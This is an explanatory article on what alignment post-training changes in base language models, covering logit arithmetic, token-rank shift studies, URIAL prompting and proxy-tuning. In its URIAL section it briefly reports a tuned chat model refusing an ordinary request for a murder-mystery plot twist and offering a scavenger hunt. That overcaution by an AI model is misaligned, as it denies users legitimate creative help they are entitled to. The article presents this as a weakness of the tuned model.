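# Token shifts and logit arithmetic between base and aligned language models

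## Base models, aligned models and the question of what alignment changes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its developers train it in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an aligned model, an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used "aligned" for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Studies that compare base and aligned models mostly use the word more loosely, for any model that has gone through assistant training, whether or not the training fully worked.

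Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes. A base model and its aligned version normally share a vocabulary, so researchers can give both the same text and compare their predictions word by word, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They can also subtract a small base model's scores from those of its tuned version and add the difference to a larger base model's scores, as in proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning. Both methods use the numbers a model computes just before it produces each word.

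### Logits, probabilities and decoding

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, a model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

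$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i* and $p_i$ is its probability. Suppose the text so far is "What is the capital of France?" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The calculation below uses invented logits for a base model and its aligned version.

| Token | Base logit | *e* to that power | Base probability | Aligned logit | Aligned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
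| Paris | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.27 |
| The | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.72 |
| What | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −1 | 0.01 |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to every logit in a column doesn't change them. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as likely.

To generate text from these probabilities, a decoding rule picks a token, which is added to the text before the model runs again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the base model in the table would begin with "Paris" and the aligned model with "The". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so on about one try in eleven the base model would begin with "What" and go on to another question. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the base model's probability for "Paris" rises from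 0.67 to 0.87, so low temperatures bring sampling close to greedy decoding. Because each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next one, a single different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

### Measuring the distance between two predictions

The usual measure of how far two next-token distributions lie apart is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the same tokens it is

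$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of *P* from *Q* is the average, over all tokens, of the logarithm of the token's probability under *P* divided by its probability under *Q*, with each token weighted by its probability under *P*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping *P* and *Q* generally changes its value.

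With the aligned model as *P* and the base model as *Q*, the table gives a KL divergence of about 0.51. Later in the text, after "The capital of France is", the aligned model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.98 and the base model 0.97, with one other token taking the rest. The divergence would then be only about 0.002, so switching models at this position would rarely change the token. But KL divergence depends on the whole distribution, not only the top token. If the aligned model gives a token 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.55, again with one other token taking the rest, greedy decoding picks the same token from both, yet the divergence is about 0.41.

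### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People or another model write example answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. The task is still next-token prediction, but on a much smaller and more uniform body of text.

Training on human preferences starts from comparisons between answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. After supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of a further set of prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model so that its answers earned a higher reward, less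 a penalty for drifting from where it began:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \,\ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The logarithm averaged over answers is a KL divergence, so the procedure discourages large departures from $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimisation, learn from ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

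Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs generated code against tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Because the reward depends on whether the answer is correct rather than how it reads, this stage is the most likely to add reasoning skill, if any stage does.

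### Competence and default behaviour

A model's competence is what it knows or can do under suitable conditions, and its default behaviour is what it does when somebody simply types a request. In base models the two differ greatly. Lin and colleagues list the usual failures: a base model repeats the question, invents further questions, adds background, or answers in an unhelpful form. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice options, although it does answer that question about half the time. These responses are unhelpful to a user, but they are sensible predictions of web text, where questions often appear next to other questions.

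A low score from a base model may therefore mean that the ability is missing or that the prompt failed to elicit it. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that any estimate of how much instruction-following comes from pre-training depends on the prompt. In the InstructGPT evaluations, human judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Some of the apparent gain from post-training was thus a change in default behaviour, and the rest might be either more of the same or new ability.

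### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They drew the testable prediction that if alignment is mostly about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to teach it.

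LIMA is LLaMa 65B, a base model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,000 example prompts and answers without reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, wrote 200 themselves, and picked 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers kept to one style. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other models, using the April 2023 versions. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with OpenAI's DaVinci003. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. In a side experiment with a smaller model, sixteen times as much data did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave the model's answers,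 but more varied prompts and better answers in the training data did.

These results are striking for so little data, and they support part of the hypothesis, because a thousand examples cannot have supplied the facts for answers on topics they never touch. Lin and colleagues were right to call this support indirect. A small training set does not imply a small change in the model. The experiment also measured how much people liked finished answers, and it compared LIMA only with other tuned models, not with LLaMa 65B before tuning, so it could not show which of the base model's predictions had changed.

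The LIMA paper also reported no results on standard benchmarks, an omission criticised in a forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*. Preference judgments are a risky substitute for benchmarks. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one model on LIMA's examples and another on maths problems. When both answered maths questions, an AI judge mostly preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers, although the maths-tuned model solved about three times as many.

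Part of the trouble lies in the wording, since the hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, note that its supporters have argued from three different facts: that a few examples suffice to adapt a model, that changing a few parameters suffices, and that a good prompt suffices. They bring these together under one quantity,

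$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of at least $\delta$ on task *T* when it can use a model with weights $\theta$. The program may contain training data, new parameters or a prompt, and all of it counts towards the length. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks which would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it.

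Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the measurements are upper bounds on its length. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Base models typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores, and post-training cut that requirement by several orders of magnitude. Defenders of the hypothesis can say that the performance was achievable before post-training. Critics can fairly ask what the program adds, since a gigabyte-long program can hold a good deal of skill itself.

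### The alignment tax

Aligned models sometimes do worse than their base models on standard tests, and researchers call the loss an alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}; D) - \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}; D)$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests *D*, $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ the pre-trained model and $\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}$ the same model after safety training. Ouyang and colleagues met the tax when reinforcement learning lowered scores on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a sentence-completion test (HellaSwag) and translation from French. Mixing some pre-training text back into the training repaired much of the damage. HellaSwag scores even rose above those of GPT-3, while the others still lagged.

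Alignment can also lower a model's performance on one benchmark while raising it on another. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), strengthening alignment lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 82.2 to 65.5. It raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, from 56.4 to 61.1.

A lower score has at least three possible explanations. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the same kind of difference, averaged over several benchmarks, and calls it "catastrophic forgetting", which assumes one of those explanations.

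A model may keep an ability after alignment but no longer show it by default. The clearest example is an early result from Askell and colleagues, who gave models of many sizes a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant. With the prompt, small models did worse on language and coding tests, while large ones did about as well as before. The prompt changed no weights, so the small models cannot have lost any ability. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports a similar gap in three finished models. One type of solution never appeared in 300 ordinary outputs, though all three models could produce it when explicitly asked. The paper presents alignment training as a plausible but unproven cause.

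Training may instead have removed the competence by overwriting the weights that carried it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests two ways to tell the difference. If careful prompting or a few worked examples bring the ability back, it was only suppressed. A failure is inconclusive, since it may just mean that nobody has found the right prompt. The guide also suggests measuring perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probabilities to real text, and treating a jump on pre-training text as forgetting. The LIMA experiment is a reason for caution, because as Zhou and colleagues trained for longer, both perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange text and the quality of the answers rose.

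Another possibility is that the test measures format. Many benchmarks accept only a short phrase or a fixed layout, so an aligned model that wraps a correct answer in a friendly paragraph may lose the point. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports results that partly fit this explanation. After the same preference training, performance barely changed on an information extraction task, fell by about 3.5 points on a structured data task, and fell by about 30 points on a request routing task. Roughly, the more closely a task's format matched the preference data, the less performance fell. Coverage alone did not explain the pattern, because the extraction task had no direct counterpart in that data.

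### Three views of alignment

There are three views on what alignment does to a base model, and more than one could be true of a single training run. The first is that alignment changes the model's style but not its competence. The second is that post-training adds competence the base model lacked. The third is that tuning the weights makes the model lose some of what it knew.

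## Evidence from token ranks that alignment mostly changes style

The best direct evidence that alignment changes style but not competence comes from Lin and colleagues, who compared each token in an aligned model's answer with the token the base model would have chosen at that point. If alignment had mostly taught a manner of answering, the two models should disagree at words like "Hello" and "However" and agree nearly everywhere else, whereas if it had added knowledge, they should disagree at the words that carry the facts.

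### The base-rank method

The comparison needs an aligned model and the base model it came from, such as Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-2-7b (2023). The aligned model answers a prompt by greedy decoding. For each token in the answer, the researchers give the base model the prompt and the preceding answer tokens, then rank all possible next tokens by the base model's probabilities. The base rank of the aligned model's token is its position in that ranking.

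If the base rank is 1, the position is unshifted, because both models would choose the same token. If it is 2 or 3, the position is marginal, because the base model would not pick the token under greedy decoding but might well pick it when sampling. If it is above 3, the position is shifted.

Suppose the prompt is "How many legs does a spider have?" and the aligned model answers "Great question! A spider has eight legs." The ranks below are invented.

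| Aligned model's token | Base model's top token | Base rank | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | A | 310 | shifted |
| question | question | 1 | unshifted |
| ! | ! | 1 | unshifted |
| A | Spiders | 2 | marginal |
| spider | spider | 1 | unshifted |
| has | has | 1 | unshifted |
| eight | eight | 1 | unshifted |
| legs | legs | 1 | unshifted |
| . | . | 1 | unshifted |

Seven of the nine tokens (78 percent) are unshifted, eight (89 percent) are in the base model's top three, and one (11 percent) is shifted. The only word that answers the question, "eight", is unshifted. The base model would hardly ever have opened with "Great", but once that word is in its context, "question" (second row) is the obvious next token. At every position, the base model continues the aligned model's text rather than its own.

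Lin and colleagues published the probabilities for one position in an answer about who created Superman. The aligned model had written that Superman was created by Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, "two American comic book", and its next word was "artists".

| Next token | Base probability | Aligned probability |
|---|---|---|
| writers | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| cre (the start of a word such as "creators") | 16.4% | 3.3% |
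| artists | 13.2% | 48.4% |
| authors | 6.0% | 2.8% |

"Artists" has a base rank of 3, so the position is marginal. The KL divergence of the aligned distribution from the base distribution is about 0.44 here, which is fairly large for a choice between two acceptable words. The table also shows how coarse the classes are. If the aligned model had chosen "authors", the position would have counted as shifted, although the base model would write that word about one time in seventeen. But when a base model puts almost all its probability on one token, a token with a probability of half a percent can rank second and count as marginal. For this reason the researchers also tracked KL divergence and the base model's probability for the aligned token.

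### What differed in three pairs of models

Lin and colleagues ran the comparison on 1,000 prompts. With Llama-2-7b and its chat version, 77.7 percent of tokens were unshifted, 14.5 percent were marginal, and 7.8 percent were shifted, so 92.2 percent were in the base model's top three.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7b with Vicuna-7b, a version that other developers had tuned on example conversations, and Mistral-7b with Mistral-7b-Instruct. They report that 5 to 7 percent of tokens shifted across the three pairs. The study's project page, *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (2023), gives a range of 5 to 8 percent, which fits the Llama-2 arithmetic better. Llama-2-Chat had preference training, while the other two aligned models had only supervised fine-tuning, so the similar shares suggest that preference training did not greatly increase the number of shifted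 tokens.

The words at the shifted positions were much the same in all three pairs. Some open an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello", "glad", or the "Great" of "Great question"). Others introduce a list ("Here", "including" and the numeral 1) or express caution or refusal ("However", "cannot", "sorry", "Instead" and "apolog", a fragment of "apologise"). The fragment "Rem" begins "Remember", which usually introduces closing advice. In an answer about dogs, the name "Chihuahua" and the figures for the animal's weight and length were nearly all at unshifted positions.

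The differences also shrank as an answer went on. Averaged over the 1,000 prompts, KL divergence fell with each later position, and the base model's probability for the aligned token rose to close to 1 near the end. The average base rank dropped below 5 after about the fifth token. One would expect this if the opening words establish what kind of text follows. After "Thank you for asking! The", for example, a base model no longer has to infer whether the page is a quiz, a forum thread or a list of questions.

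### Why the researchers credit the base model with the knowledge

The base model has only been pre-trained, so if it ranks "Chihuahua" first, it must have learned that fact in pre-training. Alignment would then have changed only the opening that leads the model to use the fact. Lin and colleagues therefore conclude that base models already know enough to follow instructions and need only a suitable prefix to show it.

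This is strong evidence about simple facts but weaker evidence about anything that depends on the earlier text, because the aligned model wrote that text and may have included hints that the base model would not have produced. Most of the prompts also asked for information, advice or conversation, where much of a good answer is ordinary explanatory prose.

The two models received different prompts. The base model's prompt put the question in a plain template with headings for query and answer, while the aligned model's used its official chat template, which for Llama-2-Chat included a paragraph telling it to be respectful, honest and safe. Some of the extra caution in its answers may come from that paragraph rather than from training. If so, the measured shift overstates the effect of training, which would support the first view.

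### URIAL, a test with no training

The researchers then tested their inference directly. If alignment mostly teaches a style, a base model should behave like an assistant when its prompt contains examples of that style. They wrote such a prompt and called the method URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"). It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

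The prompt is 671 words long and is the same for every question. It begins with a system text, adapted from the one for Llama-2-Chat, that describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Next come three questions with example answers, about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The researchers wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it suited and a closing summary. In the answer to the torture question, the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests going to the authorities. The user's question comes last, and the base model continues the text.

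URIAL changes no weights, so the only knowledge it can add is what its 671-word prompt contains, and that knowledge doesn't help answer most questions.

Lin and colleagues scored the answers on just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 test prompts they assembled. Of these, 800 were ordinary requests from existing collections, with 420 from AlpacaEval, 300 from LIMA and 80 from MT-Bench. The other 200 were requests for harmful help. GPT-4 rated answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated answers to the harmful requests for safety. When human annotators compared pairs of answers, they agreed with the automatic verdicts 87.8 percent of the time.

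| Model | Method | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | plain template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7b | three ordinary examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7b | examples retrieved for each question | 3.98 | 4.00 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Llama-2-7b | URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | tuned | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
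| Vicuna-7b | tuned | 4.43 | 4.33 | 4.60 | 4.46 |
| Mistral-7b | URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | tuned | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | plain template | 3.70 | 3.78 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2-70b | URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | tuned | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | tuned | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.74 | 4.79 |

With URIAL, Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b scored higher than their own tuned versions. Llama-2-7b scored slightly below its chat version, almost entirely because of safety. Adding five more examples raised its safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 but somewhat lowered all its other scores. URIAL also raised Llama-2-7b's factuality score by a full point over the plain template, although the prompt contained no relevant facts. Either the model had known the answers but failed to give them, or GPT-4 marked well-presented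 answers as more accurate, or both.

The exact choice of examples mattered little. Replacing all three changed Mistral-7b's average from 4.63 to 4.64, and Llama-2-70b reached 4.62 with only one example. Human judges also compared 100 pairs of answers. They called 71 percent of the Mistral pairs a tie, preferred URIAL in 20 percent and the tuned model in 9 percent. The results for Llama-2-70b were similar.

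URIAL's wins over tuned models reflect those models' weaknesses as much as URIAL's strengths. When asked for a good twist in a murder mystery, Llama-2-70b-chat declined to promote "harmful or illegal activities" and proposed a scavenger hunt. URIAL scored better by giving ten ideas for the plot. A draw with a clumsily tuned model shows that its tuning added little that the judges could see, but better tuning could add more. The researchers also found that every open model they tested, with or without URIAL, trailed OpenAI's models on coding and maths, and they thought tuning might still be necessary for those tasks and for interactive agents.

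### Where URIAL falls short of tuning

A wider test gave less favourable results. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on all of MT-Bench, where a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10. They included newer models and the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI gave them access to.

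| Base model | URIAL, first answer | Tuned, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

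URIAL scored higher than tuning on the first answer only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues used in 2023. On the follow-up it scored lower for every model, often by a wide margin, probably because all three of its examples are single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The best variant they tried reached 6.71, a point below the tuned model.

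The average MT-Bench score over both answers rose from 7.20 for the tuned Llama 2 70B to 8.74 for the tuned Llama 3 70B, but fell from 7.11 to 6.40 for the base models prompted with URIAL. The newer base model is unlikely to be worse at conversation, so the prompt probably failed to bring out what it could do. The gap between prompting and tuning, which grew from 0.09 to 2.34 points, therefore reflects both poor elicitation and whatever Meta's later post-training added, and MT-Bench scores can't separate the two.

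Decoding settings mattered more than researchers had recognised. URIAL's code used greedy decoding and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, untuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first answer, against 7.00 with URIAL. Lin and colleagues had reported no score for untuned Mistral without URIAL, so their table could not show how much the prompt added. At higher sampling temperatures, the base model's answers got worse, while the quality of the tuned model's answers hardly changed. This fits the rank evidence quite well. A base model's top-ranked token is often a good one, and tuning makes sampling less likely to pick a different token.

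Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of the prompt mattered. The system text made little difference. The examples helped through their answers. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94 when the prompt held only the answers, nearly the same as with complete examples, and 5.90 when it held only the questions. Answers from unrelated kinds of task, which had the wrong style as well as the wrong content, lowered the score to 4.13. So the base model seems to copy a style of answering, as the first view predicts, but content also had some effect, since shuffling the three answers among the three questions lowered the score to 5.04.

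Better examples raised scores, but not to the level of the tuned model. Scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. Adding three examples, found by searching through 100 candidates, to URIAL's own raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the first answer from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned model.

The researchers then compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same data. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two did about equally well on first answers with up to 50 examples. With more examples, only fine-tuning kept improving. Fine-tuning also improved follow-up answers, even though the training data contained no follow-ups, whereas adding examples to the prompt made them worse. This doesn't show that the tuned model learned new facts, but "style" is an incomplete description of what it learned if training on first answers also improved follow-ups.

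### Later models and other kinds of training

Lin and colleagues measured base ranks only for 7B models from 2023, none of which had reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Later researchers have used the same or similar methods on newer models, but much of that work studies training on maths or medicine, so it does not directly repeat the test on general assistants.

The studies most similar to the original support its findings. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the rank analysis on pairs such as OLMo-7b and found that the base and aligned models disagreed more where the base model was less certain. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model. The tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did were mostly formatting, punctuation and structure, but such tokens are common in any text,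 so a count of the most frequent ones was likely to include them anyway. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) let a small aligned model insert words into a 70B base model's answers, and most of the insertions came early, where Lin and colleagues had found the largest differences.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, behave differently. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, took answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and counted how often a smaller model's top token differed from the token in the answer, which is the same as counting base ranks above 1. Disagreement between an ordinary chat model and its base model fell as the answer went on and stayed low, as it had in 2023. Disagreement between the reasoning model and either a base or a chat model of 1.5 billion parameters fell to about 20 percent of positions,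 then climbed back to about 30 percent. The difference in size does not explain this, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout.

The tokens that differed between the models were mostly words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", clustered at the start of sentences. Li and colleagues class these words as stylistic, but they also conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction-following. The label fits these words less well than it fits "Hello", because a model that writes "wait" may go on to check its work and find a mistake.

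Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks seems to change token ranks even less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models trained on maths with Qwen3-14B-Base and found this pattern. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that even at the positions where reinforcement learning changed the distribution most, the new top token was usually already among the base model's top three.

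*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used the three token classes from 2023 after training models on reasoning problems derived from computer programs. Supervised fine-tuning left 78.9 percent of tokens unshifted and 5.5 percent shifted, close to the Llama-2 figures. Reinforcement learning left 95.1 percent unshifted and 0.2 percent shifted. The starting models included Qwen3-8B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and some had already been tuned, so these shares describe an extra round of training rather than the whole step from base model to assistant. Although reinforcement learning shifted fewer tokens, it raised Qwen3-4B's average maths score from 64.2 to 69.0, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 65.0.

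The share of shifted tokens can also be low after a model is trained on new subject matter. *ADEPT* (2025) describes a method for continuing pre-training on a specialist field by adding a few layers to a model and training only those. After training on medical text, 2.18 percent of about 645,000 tokens were shifted, well under the share in Llama-2-Chat. But the most strongly shifted tokens included "diagnosis", "diabetes", "prescription" and "MRI". After training on mathematics, the share was 1.24 percent, and the shifted tokens included "theorem" and "equation".

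The *ADEPT* result shows that the base-rank method can detect specialist vocabulary when training supplies it. This strengthens Lin and colleagues' case, because it makes the near absence of such words from the shifted positions in 2023 real evidence about what assistant training taught those models. The result also makes their figure of 5 to 8 percent much weaker evidence, because training on medicine produced a lower one.

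## How a small model's tuning is added to a large model's predictions

Token ranks show where an aligned model's predictions differ from its base model's, but not whether the same differences would make another base model behave like an assistant. One way to test this is to subtract a small base model's logits from those of its tuned version, then add the result to the logits of a larger, untuned model. If the larger model then behaves like an assistant, the difference in logits must capture much of the effect of tuning.

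Mitchell and colleagues called the method emulated fine-tuning and derived it from reinforcement learning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used the same sum in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, where they called it proxy-tuning and stated it directly as a formula.

### Any tuned model as a reweighted base model

The derivation starts from the objective that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, a reward less a penalty for drift. Mitchell and colleagues measure the drift from the base model. For a prompt *x*, the aim is to find the distribution $\pi$ over whole answers *y* that maximises

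$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of the reweighted probabilities over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes them add up to 1. To see why no other distribution does better, rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$. It becomes

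$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The penalty in the second vanishes only at $\pi = \pi^*$, so the maximum lies there.

Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and a better answer 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 2. Setting $\beta$ to 1 multiplies the better answer's weight by $e^2$, about 7.4, and raises its probability to 0.45. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the probability rises to 0.86, because a weaker penalty lets the reward move the model further from its base.

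Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it has no bearing on which answer is better. They used the equation to train models, while Mitchell and colleagues use it to describe models that already exist. For any tuned model and its base, they set $\beta$ to 1, drop the last term and call what remains the implicit reward:

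$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

Putting this reward into the solution gives back the tuned model:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x) \times \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

This identity holds for any two models because the base probability cancels. It holds after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, and even when the tuned model is worse than its base. The implicit reward therefore includes everything that training changed, such as new habits, skills and mistakes. The identity gives the ratio a useful interpretation, but it isn't evidence about what alignment does.

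### Replacing the base model with a larger one

The empirical claim comes with the next step, which keeps the small pair's ratio and swaps in a larger base model. With *S* for small and *L* for large,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{emulated}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^{L}_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x) \times \frac{\pi^{S}_{\mathrm{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{S}_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\propto$ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. In terms of rewards, this is the model that best satisfies the small pair's implicit reward while paying a penalty for drifting from the large base model.

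The swap would reproduce direct tuning exactly if the small and large tuned models were both optimal for the same reward $r$ and the same $\beta$. Each model's ratio to its own base would then be $\exp(r/\beta)$ times a constant, so the two ratios would be interchangeable. Real training doesn't reach the optimum, and a small network may be unable to represent it, so experiments are needed to determine how closely the swap matches direct tuning.

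To generate text, Mitchell and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication and division into addition and subtraction. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for the whole vocabulary, and the softmax ignores such constants, so logits can stand in for log-probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z^{L}_{\mathrm{base}} + z^{S}_{\mathrm{tuned}} - z^{S}_{\mathrm{base}}\right)$$

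This is the proxy-tuning formula. The last two terms together are the logit offset.

Mitchell and colleagues also do the reverse, adding a large pair's offset to a small base model. This lets them vary the scale of pre-training and the scale of fine-tuning separately and study what each contributes. It has little practical use, because anyone able to do it already has the large tuned model.

### Two ways of grouping the terms

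The same sum can also be written as

$$z^{S}_{\mathrm{tuned}} + \left(z^{L}_{\mathrm{base}} - z^{S}_{\mathrm{base}}\right)$$

Written as a large base model plus an offset, the formula suggests that the large model supplies the knowledge and the small pair supplies the manner of an assistant. It can also be regrouped as the small tuned model plus the difference between the large and small base models, which suggests a small assistant that gets the benefit of more pre-training. Both forms give identical numbers, so no output could be evidence for one description over the other, but they draw attention to different risks. The first raises the question of whether a small model's tuning suits a large one, and the second whether more pre-training still helps a small model that has already been tuned. Liu and colleagues use the regrouped form to explain why a larger general-purpose base model usually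 added nothing to a 7B model specialised in code.

The regrouped form also fits an observation by Mitchell and colleagues about single tokens. In a sample answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the combined model and the small tuned model gave similar probabilities at most positions and differed sharply at only a few, including part of the calorie figure.

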